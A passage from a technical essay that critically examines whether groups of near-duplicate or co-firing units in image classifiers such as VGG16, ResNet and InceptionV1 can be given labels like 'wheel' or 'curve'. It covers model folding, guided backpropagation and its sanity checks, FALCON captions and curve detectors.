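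This objection applies less to the groups in the published pictures, because they come from the middle of VGG16 and a silent unit would leave its picture blank. Still, a group could consist of one active unit and several silent ones, and its picture would look the same.

### Folding a layer into clusters

Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, replaced the greedy search with k-means clustering. The user chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for the division of the layer that minimises the total squared distance between each unit and the average of its group. The comparison can include weights and batch-normalisation settings, the latter of which IFM leaves out. Each group then becomes a single unit, a procedure they call model folding.

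They also found that IFM distorts activations. After it had removed half the weights in each layer of a ResNet18, the activations varied more from image to image than in the original network, because nothing properly corrected for the merging. Plain averaging has the opposite effect. If N units each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of E, the variance of their average is

(1 + (N − 1)E) / N

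If four units each have a variance of 1 and their average correlation is 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.625. One version of folding multiplies the average by 1.26 to restore a variance of 1. Exact copies have a correlation of 1 and need no correction, so the correction matters only because k-means also groups units that are not copies.

A folded ResNet18 still classified more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with 70% of its weights removed. When Wang and colleagues instead used magnitude pruning, which deletes the units with the smallest weights, accuracy was barely better than chance. IFM also fell well behind folding as compression increased, and did worse still on ImageNet. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the original ResNet18 experiment, merging units only in the last two blocks, IFM was slightly more accurate than folding at low compression and fell behind only at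 high compression.

A loss of accuracy after IFM therefore does not prove that the merged units had different jobs. *Vanishing Feature* similarly reports that normalising the activations after pruning considerably improves accuracy at high compression. The figures of 5% and 10% for ImageNet may thus underestimate the redundancy. Good accuracy after folding also does not prove that the members of each group were equivalent, since the correction can make up for some of their differences.

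Wang and colleagues also compared activations directly by pairing the most similar units in each layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Most pairs were highly correlated in the wide late layers, but only a few were in the narrow early layers. The correlations support the existence of shared features, because silent units cannot produce them. The pattern was different in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues doubt that the trend across layers reported for IFM holds for other networks and datasets. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks in the 70% comparison without weight decay or other regularisation. Mehta and colleagues found almost no dead units under those conditions, so silent units are unlikely to explain much of the 70% result.

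*Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared folding with magnitude pruning, but not with IFM, on more than 1,000 trained networks, including ResNets and vision transformers trained with many different settings. Folding usually preserved more accuracy, especially at moderate to high compression. On ResNet18, its advantage was typically smaller after training with SGD than with Adam, although with Adam, pruning could do better at very high learning rates. If folding's advantage reflects how similar a network's units are, two networks with the same layout and training images may have quite different numbers of near-duplicate units.

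Saukh and colleagues also prove a theorem comparing folding with pruning, which deletes some of a layer's units. Putting those units into one group instead, and leaving every other unit on its own, gives a folded layer that has one more unit than the pruned layer and is at least as close to the original weights. This holds since the average of a set of weight lists approximates them at least as well as zero does. A cluster can therefore mean very little, because the units in it may have nothing in common except that they are weak.

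### How much a group depends on the method

Raising β in IFM continues the same series of merges within a layer, so groups grow and eventually join. Merging one layer also changes the incoming weights of the next, so the groups in later layers depend on choices made in earlier ones. Grouping by raw distance favours weak units, while grouping by normalised distance can put together two strong units that IFM would keep apart. K-means assigns every unit to one of k groups, however poor the fit, whereas IFM leaves the remaining units unmerged once it reaches its threshold.

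Wang and colleagues compared k-means with greedy merging and other clustering methods, and k-means preserved the most accuracy. It is therefore the best of these methods for compression, but we can't tell from this whether the methods group the same units together. Chen and colleagues do not give the value of the threshold β they used for the groups in their pictures. A wheel group of eight units might have five members at a lower threshold and twelve at a higher one, and the four added units might respond to something other than wheels. Before labeling a group, one would want to know which units stay together when the threshold, the distance measure and the algorithm change.

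## The published pictures of equivalent groups, and what guided backpropagation can show

The names "wheel" and "legs" are based on a few pictures. Chen and colleagues published pictures for seven groups of units, all from one VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Three groups mark the cabin, the wheel and the container of trucks, each in the same three photographs. One group marks legs on horses, cats and dogs. The other three mark parts of boats, under the headings "bridge", "side" and "fore".

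The legs group is the most interesting of the seven because it is active on three kinds of animal, so it can't be a detector for any single class. A group that lights up some part of every truck, by contrast, might be responding to trucks as a whole.

All seven groups come from the middle of the network. Chen and colleagues explain that the pictures for most units in the last layer cover the whole image. Much of the redundancy that merging found is therefore among units whose pictures don't single out any part of the image.

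### What the pictures leave open

Chen and colleagues don't report the merging threshold, the layer, or the number of units in each group. They don't say how they chose the groups and the photographs, or how many other groups they looked at and could not name. They did not measure how well the marked pixels cover the part, and they show no comparison picture, such as one made from randomly chosen units.

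The number of failures matters because consistent pictures can arise by chance. If a meaningless group marked one of five regions of a truck at random in each of three photographs, the probability that it would mark the same region in all three is 5 × (1/5)³, or 1 in 25. Among 100 such groups, about four would look like part detectors, and the truck figure has three. Real groups are even more likely to produce consistent pictures, because trucks in CIFAR-10 mostly stand upright with dark shapes along the bottom. A group that responds to dark shapes under a bright surface would therefore mark the wheels in nearly every photograph.

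The wording of the claim also changed between versions. In the abstract of the preprint, Chen and colleagues wrote that a group may correspond to a "specific low-level semantic meaning", but in the list of contributions and the appendix they called the meaning "high-level". Low-level usually refers to edges, colours and textures, and high-level to objects and their parts. The pictures would look much the same whether a group corresponded to a wheel, which is a part, or only to a dark curved edge. In the ICLR version, Chen and colleagues dropped both adjectives and no longer mentioned the finding in the abstract. They also changed "suggests the possibility" to "shows the possibility", although the groups and the parts are the same in both versions.

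### How guided backpropagation works

The ordinary gradient of a unit measures how much its activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes it by starting with a signal of 1 at the unit and working down to the pixels. At each layer, it multiplies the signal by the weights and adds up what arrives at each lower unit. A lower unit passes its signal on only if it was active, because a small change cannot affect the output of a unit that ReLU has set to zero. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal itself to be positive.

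Take two pixels with brightness p = 2 and q = 1, three units A, B and C, and a unit T above them:

A = max(0, p − q) = 1
B = max(0, p + q) = 3
C = max(0, q − p) = 0
T = max(0, 4A − B + C) = 1

| Unit | Activation | Signal arriving from T | Passed on by the ordinary gradient | Passed on by guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

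The ordinary gradient is 4 − 1 = 3 for pixel p and −4 − 1 = −5 for pixel q, so raising p by 0.1 raises T by 0.3. Guided backpropagation gives 4 and −4, which are not the rates of change of anything in the network. B is the most active of the three units, but it contributes nothing to this result because its activity lowers T.

Guided pictures are much cleaner than ordinary gradients, which tend to look like noise, but they leave out much of what suppresses a unit. Suppose one unit computes max(0, 10h) and another computes max(0, 10h − f), with h for wheels and f for fur as before. In a photograph of a cat beside a car, with h = 1 and f = 3, the activations are 10 and 7. Both units send a signal of 10 back to h. The second also sends −1 back to f, but guided backpropagation discards it. Fur suppresses only the second unit, yet the two pictures are identical, so near-copies that differ in this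 way can look like perfect copies.

It is also unclear where the signal starts in the published pictures. Chen and colleagues write only that they set "the gradient of other features to be zero". They may have started at the group itself, in which case the later layers don't affect the picture. Or they may have started at a class score, such as the one for trucks, and blocked every path that did not run through the group. The picture would then also depend on the later layers, and a group that lowers the truck score might come out blank on trucks even if the group fires strongly.

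### How much of the image a middle unit sees

Calling a unit a part detector suggests that it responds to a part of an object. The network's layout determines how much of the image can affect the unit. In VGG16, every convolution has a window of three by three positions, and a pooling step after each block halves the width of the maps. Neighbouring positions are one image pixel apart in the first block, and this distance doubles with each later block. Each convolution widens the region of the image that can affect a unit by twice the distance in its block, and each pooling step widens it by that distance.

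| Block | Distance between positions | First convolution | Second convolution | Third convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | – |
| 2 | 2 pixels | 10 pixels | 14 pixels | – |
| 3 | 4 pixels | 24 pixels | 32 pixels | 40 pixels |
| 4 | 8 pixels | 60 pixels | 76 pixels | 92 pixels |
| 5 | 16 pixels | 132 pixels | 164 pixels | 196 pixels |

At the second convolution of the third block, the sixth of thirteen convolutional layers, the window is 32 pixels wide, the same as a CIFAR-10 image. For a position near the centre of the map, the window covers 30 of the image's 32 rows and columns, and the rest falls outside the image. For a position in the corner, it covers 18 rows and 18 columns. From the eighth layer on, the window covers the entire image at every position. In a network for ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32-pixel window covers only about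 2% of the image.

A unit in the middle of this VGG16 could therefore respond to a whole truck, along with the road and the sky. A unit in the third layer can respond only to a part, because its window is ten pixels wide. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that last-layer pictures cover the whole image.

The window is only an upper limit, though. Far more paths lead to a unit from the centre of its window than from the edge. With two convolutions in a row, for example, the number of paths from five neighbouring pixels along a line is 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. If a picture from the sixth layer marks only a small area, something narrowed it down. That could be the group's preference for wheels, but the drawing method also affects what appears in the picture.

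### Pictures that reproduce the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, asked why guided pictures look so clear. They proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and many filters (the sets of weights that units apply at every position), the guided picture for any class score is approximately the input image itself. Such a network is untrained, so the picture's clarity cannot come from anything learned about the object.

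A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) is enough to see why. Suppose four filters fire on it, two with weights (1, 1) and two with weights (1, −1). One filter of each pair feeds the class score with a weight of +1 and the other with −1. In the ordinary gradient, everything cancels:

(1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0)

Guided backpropagation discards the two negative signals and leaves

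(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

This is the original patch, twice as bright. Every filter that fires on a patch resembles it a little, and adding up many of these filters with positive weights cancels their differences but keeps the resemblance. Doing this for all patches redraws the image.

An accurate copy is easy to get with small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough when each covers three by three pixels in three colours. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from all pixels, did worse with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

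Guided backpropagation reproduces only part of the image when the network is trained. In a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, the guided picture of a tabby cat shows the cat clearly but loses some of the background. The picture looks nearly the same whichever class score is used to compute it. Nie and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they picked two class scores at random, computed a picture from each, and measured the distance between the two pictures. The distance was much smaller for guided backpropagation than for the ordinary gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The alteration changed the ordinary gradient a great deal but hardly changed the guided picture.

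Nie and colleagues ran another experiment that matters more for groups in the middle of a network. They loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left all later layers random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the background disappeared. Once the trained weights reached the first convolution of the fifth block, loading the rest made almost no difference. So training the convolutional layers affects what appears in the picture, but training the fully connected layers, which turn their output into a decision, has almost no effect. When they instead randomised a single layer and kept the rest trained, randomising an earlier layer damaged the picture more.

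They conclude that guided backpropagation partially recovers the image in a way that is unrelated to the network's decisions. They also compared it with a simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The results looked very similar, except that guided backpropagation also removed some of the background.

### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for any method that marks important pixels, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output down, and compares the pictures before and after. If the picture stays the same, it can't show much about what the network learned. The second test trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise the labels, and compares its pictures with those of a network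 trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and on smaller networks with images of digits and clothing. The ordinary gradient pictures changed as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the guided backpropagation pictures showed no change however much of the network they randomised. In the second test, the guided backpropagation pictures changed visibly but still marked most of a digit's strokes. Someone who saw only the picture from the network trained on shuffled labels could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

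They also warn about confirmation bias. An edge detector marks the outlines of a bird, and a viewer who expects the network to use the bird's outline will read the picture as proof that it does. A picture headed "wheel" carries the same risk, because a truck's wheel has one of the strongest outlines in the photograph.

#### The dispute over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned how much these tests prove, because the choice of images can decide the result. For example, a digit image contains nothing but the digit. If a random network and a trained network both mark the digit, both pictures may be right, and their similarity is no evidence against the method.

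To distinguish between the two explanations, they built tasks in which a correct picture must differ from a random network's picture. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. The guided pictures marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, they placed two small ImageNet photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name only the object from one set of classes. The guided picture marked the espresso and left out the baboon. The pictures from a random network and from a pretrained network without the extra training marked both.

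These results show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld illustrate them with example pictures but do not report how often the method marked the correct object across the whole dataset. Telling an espresso from a baboon in the other half of the image is also far easier than telling a wheel from the road beneath it.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised how researchers score the first test. A common score measures the similarity between the pictures before and after randomisation, and lower is better. Pure noise scores very well because two noisy pictures never resemble each other. The ordinary gradient is noisy in deep networks, so part of its good result may not depend on the trained weights.

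They also compared methods by replacing the most strongly marked regions of an image with blurred copies and measuring how far the class score fell. On the first 1,000 validation images of ImageNet, guided backpropagation clearly did better than the ordinary gradient. The regions it marks therefore tend to matter to the network, even if the picture is nearly the same for every class. The two findings are compatible because most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and blurring that object will lower the correct class's score whatever led the method to mark it.

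Binder and colleagues still accept the basic requirement that changing a network should change the explanation. They recommend using the test to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, of the methods it examined, all those that leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to randomisation. This finding does not cover guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient.

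Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the theory of Nie and colleagues to several related methods. They measured how closely a picture matches the input image by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of pixel values. The match improved with each additional layer in which they discarded negative signals. It was closer for random weights, which point evenly in all directions, than for trained weights, which favour certain patterns and lose the rest.

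In Zheng and colleagues' theory, randomising the top layers changes the pictures so little because random weights still let the signal line up with the activations below. The theory also predicts that other kinds of damage will visibly change the pictures. When the team set most of the weights in those layers to zero instead, much of the content disappeared. They think the pictures show which information from the image reaches the decision, and do not rank pixels by importance.

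The tests remain in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomisation as a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to VGG16 only as a complementary check, citing the shortcomings that Binder and colleagues described. *Playing the network backward* (2026) treats high similarity after full randomisation as a sign that a method responds only to edges and textures. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a method must pass the tests to count as an explanation, but passing is not sufficient, and the failure of guided backpropagation is still their most discussed result. Yona and Greenfeld's experiments are a good reason not to dismiss guided backpropagation altogether, but they don't show that any particular guided picture is informative. Showing that requires a comparison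 designed for the specific case.

### What this means for groups in the middle layers

Much of the criticism of guided backpropagation concerns pictures of class scores. If Chen and colleagues started the backward signal at the group, the later layers don't affect the picture, so randomising them should leave it unchanged. The similarity between guided pictures for "cat" and "busby" also doesn't matter, because the claim about a wheel group is about what the group responds to, not which class it supports.

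But recovering the image requires only small filters and the discarding of negative signals below the starting point. A unit in the sixth layer of VGG16 has five layers with ReLU beneath it. Wherever the unit fires, guided backpropagation tends to redraw whatever the lower layers respond to in that area. The crisp outline of a wheel may therefore come from the photograph, with the group contributing mainly its location.

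Zheng and colleagues found that colour is lost in the lowest layers and that the pictures concentrate on edges and textures. A unit that responds to grey road surface, for example, might fire along the bottom of every truck, where its window also includes the wheels. The wheels have stronger edges than the road, so the picture for this unit could show wheels and no road, although the unit would fire just as strongly on an empty street.

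Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of a VGG16 up to layer 12 and randomised everything after it. They then drew pictures with layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method that divides the output among the inputs step by step. The pictures still marked facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf ball, and left out grass and the surface of a lake. The trained lower layers respond strongly to the marked features, and strong activations usually dominate the layers that follow. A random mixture of units above a trained layer may therefore produce pictures that people would readily label.

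However, the cabin, wheel and container groups give different pictures of the same three trucks, while an edge detector would give the same picture of each truck for all three groups. So at this depth, guided backpropagation does carry some information about the starting units. Adebayo and colleagues mention earlier work by Mahendran and Vedaldi showing that some methods in this family barely distinguish between units, but the truck pictures are not an example of that.

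How far this holds probably depends on the layer. Zheng and colleagues used a VGG16 trained on ImageNet to compare pictures made from the strongest 10% of the activations in a layer with pictures made from the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two differed noticeably in the lowest layers, but the difference shrank to nothing higher up. The middle layers lie between these extremes, and on CIFAR-10 their windows already span most of the image.

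The pictures are thus reasonable evidence about where the group is active, which in a few photographs seems to be in areas that contain the named part. They are poor evidence about what the group responds to in those areas. The group's activations would show the location more directly. In the third block, each unit's map has eight by eight positions, and one can enlarge it and lay it over the photograph without adding outlines from the image.

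### Controls that would make the pictures informative

A few comparisons would separate a wheel group from the alternatives. None of them requires training another network.

| Control | Result that would support "wheel" | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture each member of the group alone | Each member marks the wheel | One member produces the whole picture, and others mark something else |
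| Picture random groups of the same size from the same layer | They rarely mark the wheel | They mark it about as often |
| Use the same layout with random weights | The picture spreads over the truck | The wheel stands out just as clearly |
| Use images without the part | The group stops firing | The group fires in the same place |
| Move the part within the image | The activity follows the part | The activity stays where the part was, or disappears |

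Picturing the members one by one would reveal any silent ones, but otherwise it helps only with near-copies. The random groups should contain units about as active as those in the wheel group, since a random group of silent units would give a blank picture and make the wheel group look better than it is.

The random network needs new weights in the layers up to and including the group. Randomising only the layers above the group, as the usual test does at first, would change nothing if the signal starts at the group. *Playing the network backward* keeps the trained batch normalisation values of its ResNet-50 when it randomises the other weights. In a random VGG16, the old averages and spreads could silence some units and make others fire everywhere, so it would be better to measure them again.

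When an image lacks the part, the picture alone can mislead. Researchers often rescale each picture to its own brightest pixel, which makes a response of 0.1 look as strong as a response of 10. A wheel group that barely reacts to a frog would still seem to mark something on the frog. Researchers should therefore report the activation next to the picture. Painting over a truck's wheels creates new edges, so a fair comparison would also paint over an equally large area elsewhere on the truck.

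Moving the part is the most informative of these controls. Because convolution applies the same filters at every position, a true wheel detector should also respond to a wheel in the sky, apart from small effects of pooling and the image border, while a unit that responds to the road or to dark shapes under a vehicle should not. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs use the same idea by placing the relevant object at a random position. For the legs group, one could also use images of thin upright shapes without legs, such as ships' masts.

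A score would make the results easier to compare. Someone could outline the wheels by hand in a few hundred photographs and measure what share of the brightness in each guided backpropagation picture falls inside the outlines. Suppose the wheels cover 5% of the pixels, and 60% of the brightness in the wheel group's pictures falls on them. That 60% should be compared with the scores for an edge detector and for random groups. If those are around 15%, the group clearly responds selectively to wheels, but if they are around 55%, the pictures mostly reflect the strong outlines of wheels. Scoring every group in the layer, on photographs chosen before anyone had seen the pictures, would avoid picking out lucky cases.

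## Pictures and captions of groups formed in other ways

Researchers have also made pictures of groups of units that are not near-copies of one another, and named them. If people can label these groups too, the case for labelling groups does not depend on how much duplication a network contains. But a label such as "wheel", which describes what every unit in a set of near-copies responds to, may describe only what a set of different units have in common, or only the place in the image where they all fire.

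### Captions for units that fire together

Kalibhat and colleagues developed FALCON, a method that finds words for a unit automatically. They applied it mostly to the last layer of self-supervised networks, which learn from images without class labels. For a single unit, it has five steps:

1. Run the ImageNet validation images through the network and keep those on which the unit's activation exceeds a high threshold. Units with ten or fewer such images drop out.
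2. Crop each image to the area that drives the unit, using Grad-CAM, which turns gradients into a coarse heat map.
3. Find the five captions that best match each crop in a collection of about 400 million. CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image, does the matching.
4. Score the words and phrases in these captions, and keep those that score above 0.08.
5. Discard every word that also comes up for a set of contrast images.

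FALCON scores a word on each crop by taking the best match among the captions that contain the word, or zero if none do, and then averages these scores over the crops. For example, if there are three crops and "shaggy" scores 0.3 on two of them but is missing from the third's captions, its average is 0.2.

The contrast images activate the unit only weakly, but the rest of the layer responds to them much as it does to the strongly activating images. For a unit that fires on komondors, a breed of dog with a corded white coat, step 4 gave "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The contrast images also yielded "white" and "dog", so FALCON dropped both. Dropping shared words guards against overly broad labels, but it can remove a word the description needs. If a unit fires only on dogs with cords, "dog" belongs in its description, because "corded" alone would also fit a mop.

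Kalibhat and colleagues report that single units can explain less than 20% of the representation. This is roughly the share of units that pass step 1, not the share that people managed to name. The threshold was the layer's average activation plus 16 standard deviations, and a lower one would let more units through. Among networks with the ResNet-50 layout, the share ranged from 6% to 26% in the self-supervised ones and was 0.68%, or about 14 of 2,048 units, in the ordinary classifier. Even units that passed did not always have a recognisable theme.

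Pairs of units gave clearer themes. In a self-supervised network called DINO, unit 763 responded to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and unit 1927 responded to rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that strongly activated both units showed only morel textures. Images that strongly activated units 763 and 1007 together showed coral reefs.

FALCON finds such groups automatically by listing the units above the threshold for each image and putting images with the same list together. A group needs more than ten images, and it counts as "interpretable" if those images are similar enough to one another as measured by CLIP. Most groups contain one or two units, and the largest contain nine. The ordinary ResNet-50 classifier had 91 interpretable groups, the fewest of the six networks in that comparison, while SimCLR, a self-supervised network, had 293. Since a single unit can count as a group,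 these totals do not show how many labels depended on combining units.

### What a combination can add

A combination of different units can be easier to name than any of its members because each unit rules out some of what the others respond to. In simplified form, the mushroom example works like this:

(mushroom or coral) and (mushroom or rocket) = mushroom

With a copy of the first unit in place of the second, nothing changes:

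(mushroom or coral) and (mushroom or coral) = mushroom or coral

The label "mushroom" therefore applies to the pair only when both units fire, and not to unit 763 alone, which can belong to both a mushroom group and a coral group.

The network doesn't necessarily treat the pair as a combination either. Suppose two units have activations a and b, each either 0 or 1. A later unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) fires only when both are active, but one that computes max(0, a + b) fires when either is. In the last layer before the class scores, each unit contributes to every score whether or not the other fires. A label for a pair in that layer therefore describes a set of images, but may not describe a step in the classifier's calculation.

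A more serious objection is that almost any sufficiently narrow set of images looks coherent. The images that activate two units are a subset of those that activate either one, so they will often look more alike whatever the units do. Chance alone is unlikely to explain all the groups, because two unrelated units that each fired strongly on 1% of 50,000 images would share about five, fewer than FALCON requires. But ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, and a dozen photographs of one mushroom species will activate many of the same units. Almost any pair of those units would then give a set of photographs that people find coherent. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that even the top images for random directions seemed to share a theme.

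FALCON's way of counting groups cannot be used to answer this objection, because it selects groups whose images are similar. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* likewise scores a direction by the average similarity of its top images, and narrowing the set of images can raise that score.

A fairer comparison would keep the number of images equal. If a pair of units shares 12 images, these could be compared with the 12 strongest images for each unit alone, and with 12 images that have similar activations across the whole layer. For contrast images, FALCON uses ones that weakly activate every unit in the group. Contrast images that activate one unit strongly and the other weakly would reveal more, because they show what each unit excludes.

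### What the crowdworkers judged

Kalibhat and colleagues tested FALCON's words on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw the strongly activating crops, the contrast images and the six top-ranked words, and picked the words that fitted the crops but not the contrast images. Three people judged each of about 600 words. A word counted as correct if at least 65% of them, meaning at least two of the three, accepted it.

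For the top five words, Kalibhat and colleagues report a precision of 0.86 (the share of those five words that people accepted) and a recall of 0.84 (the share of all accepted words that were among the five). People accepted 84% of all six words, so dropping one of the six at random would give nearly the same figures, a precision of about 0.84 and a recall of about 0.83. The ranking did carry some information, since people accepted 95% of the first-ranked words and, by implication, about 77% of the sixth-ranked ones.

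The evaluation supports captions for single units. Kalibhat and colleagues say each task concerned one "target feature", and their chart of agreement covers 93 of these. In a second study, on 115 units, people preferred FALCON's words to those of two other labelling methods 86% of the time. Neither study gives a separate result for pairs or larger groups, so the claim that groups are easier to interpret rests on example images and CLIP's similarity scores.

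Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) add in *CoSy* that such studies mainly test how well words fit a unit's strongest images, not its behaviour as a whole.

### Units that fire in the same place

Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, grouped units by where in an image they respond. They took a VGG16 and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further to tell cats from dogs. They then cut each of 512 photographs into squares and fed the squares through each network one at a time. For every unit in the last convolutional layer, they recorded the positions of the five squares in each photograph that produced the strongest responses. With two coordinates per square, this gave 5,120 numbers per unit.

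K-means clustering then grouped units with similar lists, producing nine "maximum activation groups" in VGG16 and eleven in ResNet-18. VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 units, so its groups contain about 57 units on average. A unit that detects eyes and one that detects the fur around them may share a group, although swapping them would change the network's output. A label for such a group names a region of the animal, which may not be what each unit detects.

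To picture a group, they set all other units in the layer to zero and ranked images by their score for a class. They then blacked out a quarter of one image and counted how many places it moved in the ranking. If a photograph of a dog moved from 40th to 90th place, the covered quarter would score 50. They divided the most important quarters into smaller squares, repeated the test, and brightened the parts of the photograph with the highest totals. Unlike guided backpropagation, this method measures actual changes in the network's output. But setting hundreds of units to zero gives the later layers input unlike any they received in training.

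Twenty-four people, eleven of them computer experts, then named the bright regions for six groups from each network, using 16 photographs per group. For each group, most votes went to fewer than three of the 13 animal parts. But the agreed names often differed between cats and dogs, so agreement about the pictures didn't always give a group a single label. For one VGG16 group, people chose the eyes on cats but the muzzle and paws on dogs. Eyes and muzzles were the most common answers overall, so the names often didn't distinguish one group from another.

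The match was much weaker on photographs of birds with marked body parts. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained both networks to tell warblers from sparrows and made pictures of each group using the 100 images that activated it most. For each image, they recorded which of 15 parts was nearest the centre of the bright region, or "background" if the centre lay outside the box around the bird. In VGG16, the two most common parts together accounted for only 21% of the images on average, and the background for 25%. If the other 75 images had been spread over the 15 parts at random, the two most common parts would still have accounted for about 17 of the 100 images. The centre is a crude measure, since a region that covers the beak and the tail has its centre on the back. Still, these results give little reason to call the groups detectors for single parts.

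### Splitting a unit into directions

O'Mahony and colleagues started with one unit and used the rest of the layer to separate the things it responds to. Their method for the unit that fired on apples and sports was as follows:

1. Take the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each image, record the average activation of all 2,048 units in the layer.
3. Cluster the images by the distance between these lists, then remove outliers and clusters with fewer than five images.
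4. Average the lists within each remaining cluster, and rescale the result to length 1.

Each average is a direction, which the paper calls a concept vector. Suppose apples activate units 1, 2 and 3 at strengths 5, 4 and 0, and sports fields activate them at 5, 0 and 4. Unit 1 is equally active for both, so it can't be used to distinguish them, but the apple direction can. Before rescaling, that direction is (5, 4, 0). Multiplying it entry by entry with an image's activations and adding the results gives 41 for apples and 25 for sports fields.

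The number of concepts depends on a distance setting that the user chooses. At a setting of 15, the apple-and-sports unit had a third cluster, of net-like patterns, which disappeared because it contained too few images. At the same setting, the images for a unit that fired on underwater scenes split into general scenes and scuba divers, but above 17 they formed a single cluster. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts may vary continuously within a layer instead of being separate.

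They also report that images in a cluster match its concept vector much more closely than they match the direction of the original unit. Much of this follows from the method, since an average of several lists tends to lie close to all of them. In a test, all eight participants spotted the image that did not belong in each of four sets. This supports the idea that each direction's top images belong together, though the odd image could be very different from the rest, such as a sports field among apples.

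### The curve family

The best-studied group of units in an image classifier is the ten curve units in layer 3b of InceptionV1, which are variants of one detector. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues claim that these units respond to curves rather than to something that merely accompanies curves, that they respond to many kinds of curve regardless of colour or brightness, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover all orientations.

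The images that most strongly activate one of these units, 3b:379, include many clocks, so a method that captions only the top images might easily return "clock". To see what else activated the unit, Cammarata hand-sorted more than 800 images from across its whole range of activations, without seeing the activations. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. When the unit fired strongly, the image almost always contained a suitable curve.

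It was less clear whether curves usually made the unit fire strongly. Strong firing is so rare that most of the images Cammarata would have classed as curves seemed to be among those with weak or no activation. He and his co-authors partly attributed this to labelling errors, since some curves were hard to see. When they weighted each activation level by its strength and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. "Curve" therefore describes this unit's strong responses much better than it describes all its responses.

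They then drew curves of their own, varying the orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The drawings contain no clock faces or wheels, so they are much better evidence than photographs alone that the unit detects curves. The unit responded less to angles than to rounded shapes, and its response grew as the angles became rounder. But tiny changes in a curve sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, so the detector is not very robust.

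Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then worked out the curve-detecting algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network. No other group described here has such varied evidence for its label. Families can also respond to patterns that have no everyday name. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family that responds where fine detail on one side meets coarse detail on the other.

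The ten curve units leave gaps between orientations, partly because other units in the layer respond to curves in two different orientations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, filled several of these gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each list of activations by adding up only a few of them. Some of its directions responded to curves at orientations that had no unit of their own. It also split a double-curve unit into two ordinary curve detectors and a weaker double one. When Gorton increased the penalty for using many directions, the double one weakened further and the other two grew stronger. Which detectors belong to the curve group therefore depends on whether one looks for units or directions. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents these results as examples, not a systematic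 survey.

### One curve space instead of many detectors

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that both the curve units and Gorton's directions are fragments of one continuous structure. Their block-sparse featurizers resemble sparse autoencoders but use blocks of several directions instead of single directions. A featurizer rebuilds each list of activations from a few active blocks, and the directions within each of those blocks can combine freely.

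A block of two directions is enough to show how this works. Suppose the network represents a curve of strength r and orientation θ as

(r cos θ, r sin θ)

A curve of strength 3 gives (3, 0) at 0° and (0, 3) at 90°. The distance from zero, which is 3 in both cases, measures how strongly a curve is present, and the position around the circle gives its orientation. The single label "curve" can therefore apply to the whole block, with orientation varying within it.

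In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found one block that stayed active for curves of every orientation. They had allowed it 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. As they rotated a drawn curve through a full turn, 59% of the variation in the block followed a pattern that repeats once per turn. Patterns repeating two and three times per turn accounted for another 18% and 12%. To check whether noise could explain the extra patterns, they fed the block a signal with only the once-per-turn pattern and matching random noise. The other two patterns then accounted for only about 0.04% each.

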